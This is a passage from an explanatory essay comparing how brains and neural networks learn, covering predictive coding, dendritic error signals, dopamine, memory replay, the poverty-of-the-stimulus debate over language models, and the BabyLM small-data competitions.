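(0 − 2/3) + (1 − 2/3) = −1/3

This is the same relation between layers as in backpropagation, but here it arises from the ordinary interaction of the network's neurons. When the activity of the inner neurons barely shifts, the two methods change the connections in nearly the same way. As in Rao and Ballard's model, each connection needs only local information.

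The shift in the inner neuron gives the smell a positive error, so the network strengthens the connection that predicts it. This partly makes up for the weaker inner neuron. If the learning rates are set so that both methods lower the predicted sound to about 0.65, backpropagation lowers the predicted smell to 0.80, while predictive coding lowers it only to 0.93.

Song, Millidge and colleagues (2024) describe "prospective configuration" as a principle of learning separate from backpropagation in *Inferring neural activity before plasticity as a foundation for learning beyond backpropagation*. A network first finds the activity that learning should produce, then changes its connections to make that activity permanent. They argue that this suits many situations animals face, partly because learning one thing interferes less with what has already been learned. If they are right, a brain might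 learn better because it doesn't match backpropagation exactly.

The basic predictive coding network has biological problems. Its connections must be equally strong in both directions, and each value neuron needs a one-to-one connection with its error neuron. In their 2019 review, Whittington and Bogacz found no evidence of such one-to-one connections in the cortex. The network is also slow, because signals pass through the error neurons on the way up. In a five-layer network, a prediction crosses nine synapses instead of four.

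### Teaching signals in dendrites

A single neuron might hold both the value and the error. Pyramidal neurons, the main excitatory cells of the cortex, receive most signals from earlier areas through connections near the cell body, and much of their feedback on distant branches called apical dendrites. In one model that Whittington and Bogacz review, these dendrites compare the feedback with a prediction of it from nearby inhibitory neurons. The difference is the error, which can alter the cell's connections by triggering bursts of firing. Because the two kinds of signal arrive in different places, the neuron can receive both at the same time. *'Backpropagation and the brain' realized in cortical error neuron microcircuits*, a model from 2026, also learns continuously without storing earlier activity.

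This is hard to test in an animal because researchers don't normally know whether a particular neuron should become more or less active to improve performance. In *Vectorized instructive signals in cortical dendrites during a brain-computer interface task*, Francioni, Tang and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by assigning the neurons' roles themselves. They chose eight to ten neurons in the cortex of each mouse, divided them into two groups, and connected their activity to a striped pattern on a screen. Activity in one group turned the pattern towards a target angle, and activity in the other turned it away. The mouse got a reward when the pattern reached the target, and all six mice learned the task.

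The researchers used a microscope to measure calcium, which rises when a neuron is active, both near the cell body and in the distant dendrite. The two signals usually rise together, so the researchers calculated how far the dendrite's signal was above or below the level expected from the cell body's signal. For example, if a cell-body signal of 10 normally goes with a dendritic signal of 8 and the dendrite reaches 9, the difference is +1.

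These differences were higher in the neurons that helped when the pattern moved towards the target than when it moved away, and the opposite was true in the neurons that hindered. This held in all six mice and is what one would expect if each neuron received a signal suited to its own role. A single signal broadcast to every neuron would have changed both groups in the same direction. A classifier using the differences in many neurons could also tell successful from unsuccessful trials before the outcome, though with only 57% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

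In other mice, the team used light to activate inhibitory neurons that act on the dendrites. This eliminated the opposing signals and disrupted learning. Nature published the study in February 2026. Mark Harnett, who led it, called it the first biological evidence of neuron-specific teaching signals in the cortex, according to MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences.

The experiment is strong evidence that such signals exist, but weaker evidence about what they do. Activating the inhibitory neurons also made the cortical neurons active less often, which might have impaired learning by itself. The dendritic signals followed changes in the error, whereas standard backpropagation uses the error itself. Francioni and colleagues also leave open whether the signals change synapses or only guide the mouse's activity from moment to moment. Neuron-specific signals are consistent with several learning algorithms,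 not only backpropagation.

Another 2026 experiment, *Distinct sensorimotor encoding in tuft dendrites and somata*, looked for such signals in ordinary movement. Mice learned to lick at one of several targets after a change in the task. After 54% of misdirected licks, they tried a second lick towards the right target. The study reports that activity in the outermost dendrites encoded actions and corrections differently from activity in the cell bodies.

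### A local self-supervised rule

A neuron might learn something useful with no information about errors elsewhere. In *The combination of Hebbian and predictive plasticity learns invariant object representations*, Halvagal and Zenke (2023) combine a kind of prediction with Hebbian learning, in which a connection grows stronger when the neurons at both ends are active together. Leaving out some technical factors, the rule is:

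change in connection = η × x × [(z_before − z_now) + λ × (z_now − z_average) / variance]

Here x is the activity of the sending neuron, z the activity of the receiving neuron and η the learning rate. The first term in the brackets opposes sudden changes in z, so the neuron learns to make its present activity predict its next activity. The second term is Hebbian, and λ sets its weight. It pushes z away from its long-run average, but more weakly when z already varies a lot. Without this term, a neuron could predict its own activity perfectly by keeping it constant.

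Suppose x is 1, the average of z is 3, its variance is 9 and λ is 1. If z jumps from 4 to 6, the total in brackets is −2 + 0.33 = −1.67, and the connection weakens. If z stays at 6, the total is 0 + 0.33 = 0.33, and the connection strengthens. Over time, the neuron comes to respond more to inputs that persist. When a cup turns in someone's hand, the light reaching each point of the eye changes quickly, but the object is still a cup. Simulated networks using the rule learned to respond to objects despite such changes. The model also reproduced how experience changed what neurons in the visual cortex of monkeys responded to most.

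Nobody labels the cup, and each connection uses only information available at the neurons it joins. The rule avoids most of the credit-assignment problem by giving each neuron its own objective. However, an early layer gets no information about what would be useful to later layers. The rule also predicts that things will stay much the same, which works better for objects in view than for the next word of a sentence.

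### Dopamine and the division of labour

In 1999 the neuroscientist Kenji Doya proposed that different parts of the brain specialise in different kinds of learning. The cortex would learn without supervision, from regularities in its input. The cerebellum, at the back of the brain, would learn from errors delivered by a separate pathway, the climbing fibres. The basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain, would learn from rewards signalled by dopamine.

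The best-known evidence concerns dopamine. In 1997 Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague compared recordings from monkeys with temporal-difference learning, a method that Richard Sutton had helped develop for machines. The method learns from the error:

error = r + V_next − V_now

Here r is the reward at this moment, and V is the total reward the animal expects from then on. The table applies this to a light followed by juice worth 1, leaving out a factor that discounts later rewards.

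| Event | r | V_now | V_next | Error | Dopamine neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Juice without warning | 1 | 0 | 0 | +1 | fire more |
| Light, once the monkey knows it means juice | 0 | 0 | 1 | +1 | fire more |
| Juice after the light | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | no change |
| No juice after the light | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 | fire less |

The neurons therefore responded to the difference between expected and actual reward, not to the juice itself. They also show that a brain can signal a negative error by a drop in firing. Unlike backpropagation, dopamine delivers roughly the same signal to many cells.

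Evidence from the cerebellum also fits Doya's proposal. *Cerebellar involvement in an evidence-accumulation decision-making task* recorded the cells that receive the climbing fibres while mice chose between left and right, and 82% of these cells were more active after errors than after rewards. But with only two choices, an error on one side shows that the other was correct, so the experiment can't clearly separate supervised learning from learning by reward.

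The division is least clear in the cortex. *Distributed representations of temporally accumulated reward prediction errors in the mouse cortex* found neurons that tracked these errors in five cortical regions, and Francioni's mice had signals related to reward and error in their cortical dendrites. The cortex may learn mostly from its input, but it evidently has access to information about rewards and errors too.

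### Forgetting and replay

A brain also has to learn new things without losing old ones. Artificial networks are prone to losing what they learned earlier, which is called catastrophic forgetting, because many facts share the same connections. Suppose a network predicts whether an animal can fly by adding two connection strengths, one for "bird" and one for "small". Both strengths start at 0. The network first trains on robins, which are small birds and should score 1, and both strengths rise to 0.5. It then trains only on penguins, which are birds but not small and should score 0, and the strength for "bird" falls to 0. Robins now score only 0.5. If the network keeps alternating between robins and penguins, the strength for "bird" settles at 0 and the strength for "small" at 1, which gives the right score for both animals.

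In 1995 Jay McClelland, Bruce McNaughton and Randall O'Reilly used this kind of interference to explain why the brain might need two learning systems. In their theory of complementary learning systems, the hippocampus, a structure below the cortex, stores individual experiences quickly and keeps them separate. The cortex learns slowly and extracts what many experiences have in common. The hippocampus later reactivates its memories, so the cortex can learn from new experiences mixed in with old ones.

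Experiments on rats support part of the idea that hippocampal replay trains the cortex on a mixture of old and new experiences. In 1994 Matthew Wilson and Bruce McNaughton found that hippocampal cells that had fired together while a rat explored tended to fire together again when it slept. In 2009 Gabrielle Girardeau and colleagues used electrical stimulation to interrupt the brief bursts of activity in which much of this replay occurs. These rats learned a maze less well than rats that received the same stimulation at other times. Replay therefore seems to matter for memory, although the experiment does not show that it works by training the cortex in this way.

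Machine learning uses the same remedy. Programs that learn video games by reinforcement often store past moves and train on random samples of them, and a Princeton model of infant learning also uses replay. Pretraining a language model mixes its documents, so facts about penguins are interleaved with facts about robins. Once people are using the model, though, its parameters usually stay fixed, so a new fact is available to it only while the fact is in the prompt or in notes that software saves for later prompts.

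In Patel's October 2025 interview *Andrej Karpathy*, Karpathy, an AI researcher who had worked at OpenAI, compared the prompt to working memory and the parameters to a "hazy recollection" of something read a year ago. According to a calculation Patel offered, Llama 3's 70-billion-parameter version stores about 0.07 bits in its parameters per token of training text, but about 320 kilobytes in temporary memory per token of a prompt, some 35 million times as much. These figures measure storage, not how much the model learns from a token, but they show how differently it handles training text and prompts. Karpathy suggested that people move the day's experiences into long-term memory during sleep and that language models lack an equivalent. He also said it was not obvious what part of a model would correspond to a hippocampus.

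Sutton regards forgetting as a weakness of current training methods. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he calls it "totally curable" with a modified form of backpropagation that he and Javed are developing for systems that never stop learning.

### Sutton and Karpathy on how animals learn

Sutton's larger objection, in Patel's September 2025 interview *Richard Sutton*, is that language models learn from examples of what people wrote, while animals learn by acting and observing the consequences. He argued that "supervised learning is not part of the way animals learn". An infant waves its hands and moves its eyes, but nobody shows it the correct muscle movements. In his view, learning from text teaches a model what a person would say, not what will happen in the world. He also thinks a model has no real goal, because predicting a token does not change the world, and that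 it cannot be surprised in a useful sense, because an unexpected reply does not change its parameters.

Patel objected that people learn a great deal by imitation. He cited the anthropologist Joseph Henrich's argument that nobody could work out alone how to hunt seals in the Arctic and prepare them safely. Sutton accepted this but called imitation a small addition to the trial-and-error learning and prediction that humans share with other animals. He said that someone who understood a squirrel would be almost all the way to understanding human intelligence.

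Karpathy (2025) replied in the post *Animals vs Ghosts*. He agreed that animals do not learn from labelled actions, since even an animal that watches another has to produce its own movements. But he disagreed about the starting point, because a newborn zebra can run after its mother within minutes, which it could hardly have learned by trying random movements. He therefore calls pretraining "our crappy evolution", a practical way to give a network useful abilities before it learns from rewards. He calls the result a "ghost", an imitation of human documents that need not work like an animal. In his own interview with Patel, he added that people use reinforcement learning mostly for motor skills and little for solving problems. He offered this as his impression, and the dopamine findings do not settle it, because they show that brains learn from rewards but not how much human reasoning depends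 on such learning.

Sutton and Karpathy disagree less about prediction than their language suggests. Sutton lists prediction among the basic learning processes of animals, and says that animals build their model of the world from everything they sense, of which reward is only a small part. This kind of learning is close to self-supervised learning. The main difference is that an animal predicts the results of its own actions and can test those predictions by acting, whereas a model in pretraining predicts text that its outputs don't change. Reinforcement learning after pretraining narrows this gap, because the model's rewards then depend on its own attempts.

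The difference matters when children learn to speak. A child who hears "ball" knows what the word should sound like, but not how to move the tongue and lips to produce it, and has to find out by trying. A language model can skip that step because it reads and writes the same tokens.

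## What is built in before learning starts

Karpathy's comparison of pretraining with evolution raises the question of how much a child has before hearing any language. Noam Chomsky and many other linguists hold that children start with knowledge of grammar. Their best-known argument, the poverty of the stimulus, is that children hear too little evidence to learn grammar without such knowledge. Saffran's team found that infants can pick out familiar groups of syllables from statistics alone, but the grammatical rules in this argument are much harder to detect.

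### How children form questions

English speakers turn "The boy can read" into the question "Can the boy read?" by moving the auxiliary verb to the front. The sentence "The boy who has talked can read" has two auxiliaries, so a learner needs a rule for choosing which one to move. *How poor is the stimulus?* (Yedetore, Linzen and colleagues, 2023) compares two possible rules.

| Rule | Resulting question |
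|---|---|
| Move the auxiliary of the main clause | Can the boy who has talked read? |
| Move the first auxiliary | Has the boy who talked can read? |

The second rule is simpler because it needs only the order of the words, whereas the first requires the learner to treat "the boy who has talked" as a single unit. Both rules give the right result for nearly every question a child hears, and only questions like "Can the boy who has talked read?" show that the second is wrong. Yang, Bisazza and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument*, cite an estimate that fewer than 0.1% of the sentences addressed to children are of this kind. That could still be a fair number, because sentences addressed to children average about five words. Ten million words therefore contain about two million sentences, and 0.1% of those is 2,000.

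In a 1987 experiment by Stephen Crain and Mineharu Nakayama, children under about four and a half formed such questions correctly 38% of the time, and older children, up to almost six, 80%. Even the younger children's mistakes rarely followed the "first auxiliary" rule. Chomsky's school concludes that children are predisposed to consider only rules about phrases.

This conclusion has two weak points. First, children may learn from indirect evidence, since "he" can replace all of "the boy who has talked" and such phrases also act as units in many other sentences. Second, a predisposition to group things into units within units might also be useful for planning or vision, in which case it would not be knowledge of grammar.

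### Gold's theorem

Supporters of innate grammar have often cited a theorem that E. Mark Gold proved in 1967. Gold imagined a learner that receives the sentences of a language one at a time and guesses the language after each. Nobody tells the learner which sentences are ungrammatical. The sentences can come in any order, but each one appears eventually. To succeed, the learner must at some point settle on the right language and never change its guess again, for every language in a given class and every order of sentences. Gold proved that no learner can do this if the class contains all finite languages and at least one infinite one.

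For example, suppose the possible languages are {a}, {a, aa}, {a, aa, aaa} and so on, plus the infinite language that contains every string of a's. An opponent repeats "a" until the learner guesses {a}. The learner must eventually do so, because otherwise it would fail when {a} is the true language. The opponent then adds "aa" and waits for the learner to guess {a, aa}, then adds "aaa", and so on. The learner eventually receives every string of the infinite language but never stops changing its guess.

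The result does not apply if the learner has only a limited number of languages to choose from, which is why it seemed to support innate restrictions. But it also depends on allowing sentences to be chosen to mislead the learner, which parents do not do. If sentences occur with stable probabilities, a learner can treat the absence of a sentence as evidence. Suppose "aa" makes up 1% of the sentences in one possible language and never occurs in another. The chance of hearing 1,000 sentences of the first language without "aa" is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000. Next-token prediction also uses this kind of evidence, because raising the probability of tokens that occur lowers the probability of those that don't.

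In 2007 Nick Chater and Paul Vitányi proved that an ideal probabilistic learner could learn any computable language from grammatical sentences alone. Kodner, Payne and Heinz (2023), in *Why Linguistics Will Thrive in the 21st Century*, point out that this learner relies on calculations no computer can carry out, and that the proof assumes limits on how the sentences are generated. Gold had already proved a similar positive result for sentences presented in restricted orders. Neither Gold's theorem nor Chater and Vitányi's shows whether a child could learn grammar from the amount of speech they hear in a few years.

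### Chomsky's school and its critics

The dispute intensified after ChatGPT's release in late 2022. In *The False Promise of ChatGPT* (2023), Chomsky, Roberts and Watumull wrote that a child can develop a grammar from "minuscule data" because a genetically installed universal grammar limits which languages people can learn. They claimed that language models have no such limits and so learn humanly possible and impossible languages "with equal facility". They also suggested that a model might misread "John is too stubborn to talk to" as meaning that John won't talk to anyone.

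In *Modern language models refute Chomsky's approach to language*, a chapter first circulated in 2023, Piantadosi (2024) says that models of the time already interpreted that sentence correctly. Piantadosi argues that these models learned almost all the grammar that was supposed to require Chomsky's proposed principles, even though nobody built any of those principles into them. In an informal test, Piantadosi asked ChatGPT to turn "The accordion that is being repaired is out in the rain" into a question, and it correctly moved the second "is" to the front.

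This is a strong argument against the claim that no general learner could acquire such grammar. It is weaker against the poverty of the stimulus argument, which concerns learning from what children hear. Piantadosi acknowledged that language models receive at least a few thousand times more data than children, but expected that small design changes would allow them to learn from much less.

Kodner and colleagues answer that children hear at most about ten million words a year, and can learn from so little only if the set of possible grammars is restricted. They also dispute that neural networks are blank slates. In one experiment they cite, networks were trained on a few examples that fitted both a hierarchical and a linear rule. The rule they learned depended on their design, with transformers learning the hierarchical rule and some other networks the linear one. In their view, any change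 that let a model learn from less data would amount to some form of universal grammar. Part of the disagreement is therefore about terminology, because Piantadosi also accepts that a learner needs biases. The substantive question is whether those biases are specific to language.

Kodner and colleagues also doubt that the usual grammar tests show knowledge of grammar. In a standard set of sentences testing subject–verb agreement, a model could get every answer right by making the verb agree with the first noun. Neural networks have also repeatedly failed to reproduce a pattern in children's mistakes. Children often regularise irregular verbs, as in "feeled" for "felt", but very rarely make the opposite mistake, such as "wang" as the past tense of "wing".

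Some linguists in Chomsky's tradition concede part of the criticism. In *Is it the end of (generative) linguistics as we know it?* (2025), Chesi accepts that there is evidence against the poverty of the stimulus. In a later reply, *A Conclusive Remark on Linguistic Theorizing and Language Modeling* (2025), Chesi denies that the models' success refutes generative linguistics as a whole, and adds that a child's innate endowment corresponds to a network's architecture, not to the trained model. A fair test therefore has to train a network on roughly what a child hears.

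### Testing the argument with less data

Yedetore and colleagues trained LSTMs and transformers to predict the next word in 8.5 million words of speech addressed to American children. They then had the networks choose among six versions of each question. Only 26% of the LSTMs' choices and 27% of the transformers' followed a rule based purely on the main clause. The most common choice moved the first auxiliary to the front, turning "The dog who has seen a boy did try" into "Has the dog who has seen a boy try?"

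In a second experiment, they trained networks to turn statements into questions, using 10,870 real examples. On ordinary sentences, the networks almost always got the question's first word right. When the two rules gave different answers, the networks began the question with the first auxiliary more often than the main one, and sometimes favoured a particular word. The researchers think this supports the idea that children have an innate bias towards hierarchical structure, but note that the networks lacked the intonation, sights and social contact that might also help a child.

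Yang and colleagues tested more kinds of grammar and stripped the smaller training sets of every sentence that directly showed the right rule. The models had to give the grammatical sentence in each pair a higher probability, so guessing would score 50%. Besides questions, the table covers "islands", phrases that a question word cannot be moved out of, and reflexives, as in "The boy said the girl likes herself" (not "himself").

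| Training text for a GPT-2-style transformer | Questions | Islands | Reflexives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million words, direct evidence removed | 55.7% | 68.2% | 52.8% |
| 50 million words, direct evidence removed | 53.8% | 72.2% | 65.1% |
| 100 million words, nothing removed | 51.9% | 81.5% | 73.1% |
| GPT-2's original 40 GB of web text | 78.7% | 95.1% | 77.5% |

The researchers conclude that transformers can generalise from indirect evidence. This seems right for islands, but the evidence for questions is poor, because a program that only counted sequences of up to five words scored 60.7% after training on the same 10 million words, above the transformer's 55.7%. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored over 90% on every part of the test, so the difficulty lies in learning from little data.

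Yang and colleagues also tested three kinds of built-in help. They trained one model on nested brackets before English, guided another's attention with sentence structure, and made a third attend mainly to nearby words at first. These changes generally improved scores on broad grammar tests, but each helped with only some of the harder constructions. If children have a built-in advantage, it does not seem to be any one of these three, at least in the form tested.

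Researchers had earlier disagreed directly about islands. Wilcox, Futrell and Levy (2021) found that language models learned where a question word can and cannot be linked to a gap later in the sentence, and took this as evidence against the poverty of the stimulus for islands. In *Large Language Models and the Argument from the Poverty of the Stimulus*, Lan, Chemla and Katzir looked at rarer sentences with two gaps. In "the book that Mary bought and John read", both verbs lack an object, and English does not allow "the book that Mary bought and John read the paper". In "Which letters did you file without reading?", "which letters" is the object of both "file" and "reading".

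Models trained on roughly as much text as a child hears did not learn such patterns adequately. One of them improved considerably when the researchers added artificial examples of the two constructions. Lan and colleagues tentatively conclude that natural input contains too few examples, which supports Chomsky's argument. The improvement shows that this network could learn the pattern but had lacked the evidence. It doesn't show whether a different general learner could manage with the original text.

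### Impossible languages

Chomsky's claim about impossible languages was easier to test, because anyone can alter English and train a model on the result. In *Mission*, Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2024) altered the text of BabyLM, a competition for training models on about as much language as a child encounters. They trained five small GPT-2 models from scratch on each altered language. The table applies some of their rules for altering English to an invented sentence, "She feeds the three hungry cats."

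| Rule | Example |
|---|---|
| New random order for every sentence | hungry . She cats the feeds three |
| One fixed scrambled order for each sentence length | cats the . She three feeds hungry |
| Same reordering within every group of three tokens | the She feeds cats three hungry . |
| Every other token first, then the rest | She the hungry . feeds three cats |
| Reversal after a random marker R | She feeds R . cats hungry three the |
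| Verb ending (S for singular) four words after the verb | She feed the three hungry cats S . |

On 10,000 test sentences, the models predicted unaltered English best. Random order was the hardest, followed by the fixed scrambles and then the local ones. Reversed languages were much closer to English in difficulty, and the rule that counts four words made very little difference overall. However, the models predicted verb endings less well when they had to count words than when the ending came straight after the verb. Chomsky and colleagues were therefore wrong that models learn all such languages equally easily.

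Random word order, however, is hard for any learner, so its difficulty is not evidence of a human-like bias. Seven different tokens can appear in 5,040 orders, so shuffling them adds up to log₂ 5,040 = 12.3 bits of uncertainty per sentence. *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language* (2025) similarly objects that the hard languages are simply more complex or random. It also stresses that several of the other impossible languages were almost as easy as English. The fixed scrambles are a better test because they are reversible, so an ideal predictor would do equally well on them and on English. GPT-2 did worse on them than on English, probably because next-token models learn best when related words are close together, as Kallini and colleagues suggest.

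Hunter's *Kallini et al. (2024) do not compare impossible languages with constituency-based ones* (2024) raises a different problem. Linguists say that human grammar refers to phrases, or constituents. But in the comparison language for verb endings, the ending comes immediately after the verb, which a rule about word positions describes just as well. The experiment thus compares two positions for the ending, rather than a rule about positions with a rule about phrases.

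Results from other languages are less favourable to the models. *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally* (2025) applied the same method across languages and found no stable boundary between possible and impossible ones. Models often learned the impossible version more easily, and each real language tended to resemble its own altered versions more than it resembled other real languages. *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language* (2025) calls Kallini and colleagues' ranking arbitrary because no linguistic measure explains why one language should be more impossible than another. Evidence about people is also limited, since nobody can raise a child in a scrambled language as an experiment.

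*No Such Thing as a General Learner* (2024) argues that even a clear preference for real languages would be unsurprising, because engineers designed these models to learn human languages.

### A middle position

In *How Linguistics Learned to Stop Worrying and Love the Language Models*, Futrell and Mahowald (2025) argue that language models learn nontrivial parts of linguistic structure and can therefore help test theories about it. They reject both the view that models are irrelevant to linguistics and the view that models make theories of grammatical structure obsolete. Both researchers also worked on the impossible-language experiments, so criticisms of those experiments are directly relevant to their argument.

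Lupyan (2025), in *Large language models have learned to use language*, supports them and objects to judging models by whether they fit one theory. Children speak long before they can say whether a sentence is grammatical, so a model's failure to explain its judgements need not mean it lacks the grammar. The 2025 commentary on impossible languages takes the opposite view, that a model which easily learns languages people cannot learn is a false model of human learning.

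In their reply to such critics, *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026), Futrell and Mahowald identify two mistakes: assuming that a model trained on strings of words can know only shallow statistics, and treating the models of 2026 as the best there will ever be. The second point is fair, but it also means that researchers cannot use current models' failures to establish what must be innate, or count future successes as evidence yet.

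### Evolution as pretraining

Perhaps children need less data because evolution has already done the brain's pretraining. The size of the genome limits how literally one can take this idea. Human DNA has about 3 billion base pairs, and each can be one of four kinds, which takes 2 bits to record:

3 × 10⁹ × 2 bits = 6 × 10⁹ bits = 750 megabytes

The genome can hold 750 megabytes of information, which has to cover the rest of the body as well as the brain. Storing one bit for each of the brain's roughly 10¹⁴ synapses would take about 17,000 times that capacity. Specifying which of some 80 billion neurons each synapse connects to would take about 36 bits per synapse, or 600,000 times the capacity.

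The human genome is too small to list every connection in the brain, a limit that the neuroscientist Anthony Zador called a genomic bottleneck in 2019. A worm with 302 neurons and about 7,000 synapses could have its whole wiring diagram in its genes, because a list of the connections would take only about 8 kilobytes. Human genes must instead encode general rules, such as which types of cell connect to each other. Zador argued that such rules can still produce a great deal of innate behaviour, and that most of what animals do depends more on them than on learning.

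The human genome's 750 megabytes could hold 375 million parameters at 16 bits each, slightly more than the larger BERT has. Llama 3.1 405B would need more than a thousand times as much space, so evolution can't have given children anything like the stored knowledge of a large pretrained model. An innate bias towards hierarchical grammar is still possible, because it might need very little space. The program that defines a transformer and its training takes only a few kilobytes, and the genome's contribution to the brain is more like that program than like the trained parameters.

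Chomsky once used a similar calculation to argue against learning, saying that a child could not set 10⁹ parameters in the 10⁸ seconds of childhood. Piantadosi replies that the genome could not set all the brain's connections either, so the argument must be flawed. A single experience can change many connections at once, just as one step of gradient descent changes many parameters. Most connections also don't need an exact value.

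Evolution's contribution may have little to do with grammar. At a symposium reported by MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences, the computer scientist Jacob Andreas said that it concerns the broader reasoning and learning problems that living things have always faced. Joshua Tenenbaum, a cognitive scientist at MIT, said that "humans are intelligent from the start" and build more complex abilities on simple ones. His work draws on the theory that infants begin with structured knowledge of objects and people, for example that a hidden object still exists and that people act to achieve goals.

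A team led by Tenenbaum's colleague Vikash Mansinghka built a system that infers people's goals from what they do, and it succeeded on 98% of a set of tasks based on infant development. This shows that such knowledge is useful for those tasks, but the engineers supplied much of it. It is harder to show that infants are born with it, because a baby a few months old has already spent hundreds of hours watching objects and people. If infants do have it, they could use it to learn language. A child who knows that people act on goals can guess that someone reaching for a cup and saying "cup" is probably talking about the cup, which narrows the possible meanings before any grammar is involved.

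## Models trained on as much language as a child hears, 2023 to 2026

Children need far less language than models do, possibly because they have innate knowledge or because they get more from their surroundings than words. Researchers have begun to test these explanations by training models on only as much language as a child hears, and in some cases on the actual words one child heard.

### The gap in numbers

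Microphones in eight American homes give a good estimate of how much talk surrounds a young child. Raviv, Tsyhanov and colleagues (2026), in *The Richness of Experience*, measured between 2,670 and 3,806 words per hour during stretches of continuous speech, with a median of about 3,520. They assume that from the age of 14 months a child hears such speech for eight hours a day, which gives a yearly total of:

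3,520 × 8 × 365 ≈ 10.3 million words

Other estimates are similar. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) cites evidence that by the age of five, after hearing about 50 million words, children process grammar much as adults do. Michael Frank, a cognitive scientist at Stanford, told MIT Technology Review that toddlers start producing sentences after hearing 10 to 30 million words (Wilkins, 2026, *Even Babies Are Still Way Better at Learning Than AI Models*).

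Llama 3.1 405B was trained on 15 trillion tokens, 150,000 times the roughly 100 million words a child would hear in ten years at the Princeton rate. Tokens are usually a little shorter than English words, so the ratio in words is nearer 110,000. The Max Planck Institute for Psycholinguistics' *Brains over Bots* estimates that a person who learned language at ChatGPT's rate would need 92,000 years. At ten million words a year, that is only 0.9 trillion words, so the estimate is low for recent models.

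### Whether seeing makes up the difference

LeCun argues that such comparisons leave out most of what a child receives. In 2024 he put a large model's training text at 10¹³ tokens of two bytes each. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and LeCun assumed that each of the two million fibres in the optic nerves carries 10 bytes per second:

text: 10¹³ × 2 = 2 × 10¹³ bytes

vision: 16,000 × 3,600 × 2,000,000 × 10 ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁵ bytes

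On these figures, the child has received more than 50 times as much data as the model. The result depends heavily on the rate per fibre, which is uncertain. In later talks, LeCun assumed one byte per second per fibre and a model trained on more text, which made the two totals about equal.

Bytes, like the bits in LeCun's cake analogy, are also a poor measure of how much a learner can use. Two views of a kitchen a second apart are nearly identical, and most of what they contain is unrelated to what anyone is saying.

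Children who are blind from birth provide a better test of whether children need visual data to learn language from so few words. If they did, blind children would need vastly more words or fail to learn, and they do neither. In 2024 Erin Campbell and colleagues compared the vocabularies of 40 blind children with those of several thousand sighted ones. The blind children were about half a year behind on average, with large differences among them, but they said much the same kinds of words. Blind children also learn words about seeing. In 1985 Barbara Landau and Lila Gleitman described a blind girl who raised her hands when told to "look up", while sighted children wearing blindfolds tilted their heads back. She had worked out a meaning for "look" that suited the way she explored things.

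Vision therefore seems to help children learn their first words sooner, but it can't account for a 100,000-fold gap. The comparison doesn't show that words alone are enough, because blind children still touch and hear things, and people talk to them about what they are holding. It also doesn't address part of LeCun's argument, because he is mainly interested in how children come to understand the physical world, which language learning doesn't directly test.

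### The BabyLM competitions

BabyLM, the competition whose text Kallini and colleagues scrambled, limits how many words a model can be trained on and lets entrants change almost everything else. Since 2023 it has had one track for models trained on at most 100 million words and another for at most 10 million. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Gul, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) describes the fourth round, which adds a track for models that learn English, Dutch and Chinese together. The organisers' English collection for the larger track contains 28.4 million words of conversations with children, 25.5 million of children's stories, 21.8 million of film subtitles and 15.3 million of simplified Wikipedia, with adult conversation making up most of the rest. Entrants may replace any of it with other text.

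The main grammar test, BLiMP, has 67,000 pairs of sentences such as "The girls saw themselves" and "The girls saw herself". It is scored in the same way as Yang's tests, and guessing would score 50%. The table shows scores that Bazin and colleagues collected.

| Model | Words of training text | BLiMP score |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-style model from before the competition | 10 million | 73% |
| ELC-BERT, winner in 2023 | 10 million | 80% |
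| GPT-BERT, winner in 2024 | 10 million | 81% |
| GPT-BERT | 100 million | 86% |
| GPT-2 | 100 million | 75% |

Individual people agree with the intended answer about 90% of the time, and their combined judgement is right on 96% of pairs.

The winners changed the network or the objective. In ELC-BERT, each layer receives its own mixture of the outputs of all the layers below it. GPT-BERT trains one network on both masked-word and next-token prediction. It predicts a hidden word at the position just before it, as GPT does, so the two objectives can share the same parameters. Both winners in 2025 built on GPT-BERT and hid easily predicted words less often, so more of the training went to difficult ones.

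Training on ten times as much text reduced GPT-BERT's error rate from 19% to 14%, or by about a quarter. If another tenfold increase reduced it by the same proportion, the model would reach 90% accuracy, close to one person's score, after a billion words. That is 20 times what a five-year-old has heard, though two measurements are weak evidence for such a forecast. More text seems to help little with the hardest constructions. Bazin and colleagues find that increasing the training text from 10 million to 100 million words left accuracy similar on constructions that models already handled well, and didn't significantly improve it on those they handled badly, such as the questions in Chomsky's argument.

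These models do worse on some other tests than on BLiMP. The first competition included Warstadt's artificial tasks, in which a grammatical rule competes with a superficial one. Most entries followed the superficial rule, and even the winner of the 100-million-word track had only a weak preference for the grammatical one. Frank said that when you train GPT-2 on 30 million words, "you get a nonsense generator ...". Such a model can still get a respectable BLiMP score, because recognising the better of two sentences is much easier than writing a sensible one.

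The word limits also make the models' training seem more like a child's learning than it is. A model can go through its text repeatedly, and the first two rounds had no limit on how often. After the organisers found that entries using more computation did better, they set a limit of ten passes in most cases, so a model in the larger track can still process a billion words. The 2024 winner trained on equal parts of the BabyLM collection, educational web pages and Cosmopedia, a collection of text written by a larger language model. Only about 10% of the winner's text was speech to children. The larger model had learned from an enormous amount of text, and some of what it learned could have reached the winner through Cosmopedia.

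### More child-like training

Making training more child-like has done little to improve scores. Children hear short, simple sentences first, so entrants tried sorting the text by sentence length, variety of vocabulary or grammatical complexity. None of these orders helped consistently. Choosing examples by how much they affected the model's predictions made a bigger difference, but it isn't clear what the equivalent would be in a child.

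Entrants have also tried pictures and conversation. In one track, models could learn from captioned images, and none beat the organisers' baselines. In another, a second language model could write text for the learner or score its attempts, and none of these entries beat the best ones trained on text alone. That result is weak evidence about human conversation, since a language model scoring written sentences has little in common with a parent who can see what the child is reaching for. Gul and colleagues dropped both as separate tracks in 2026, partly because few people had entered.

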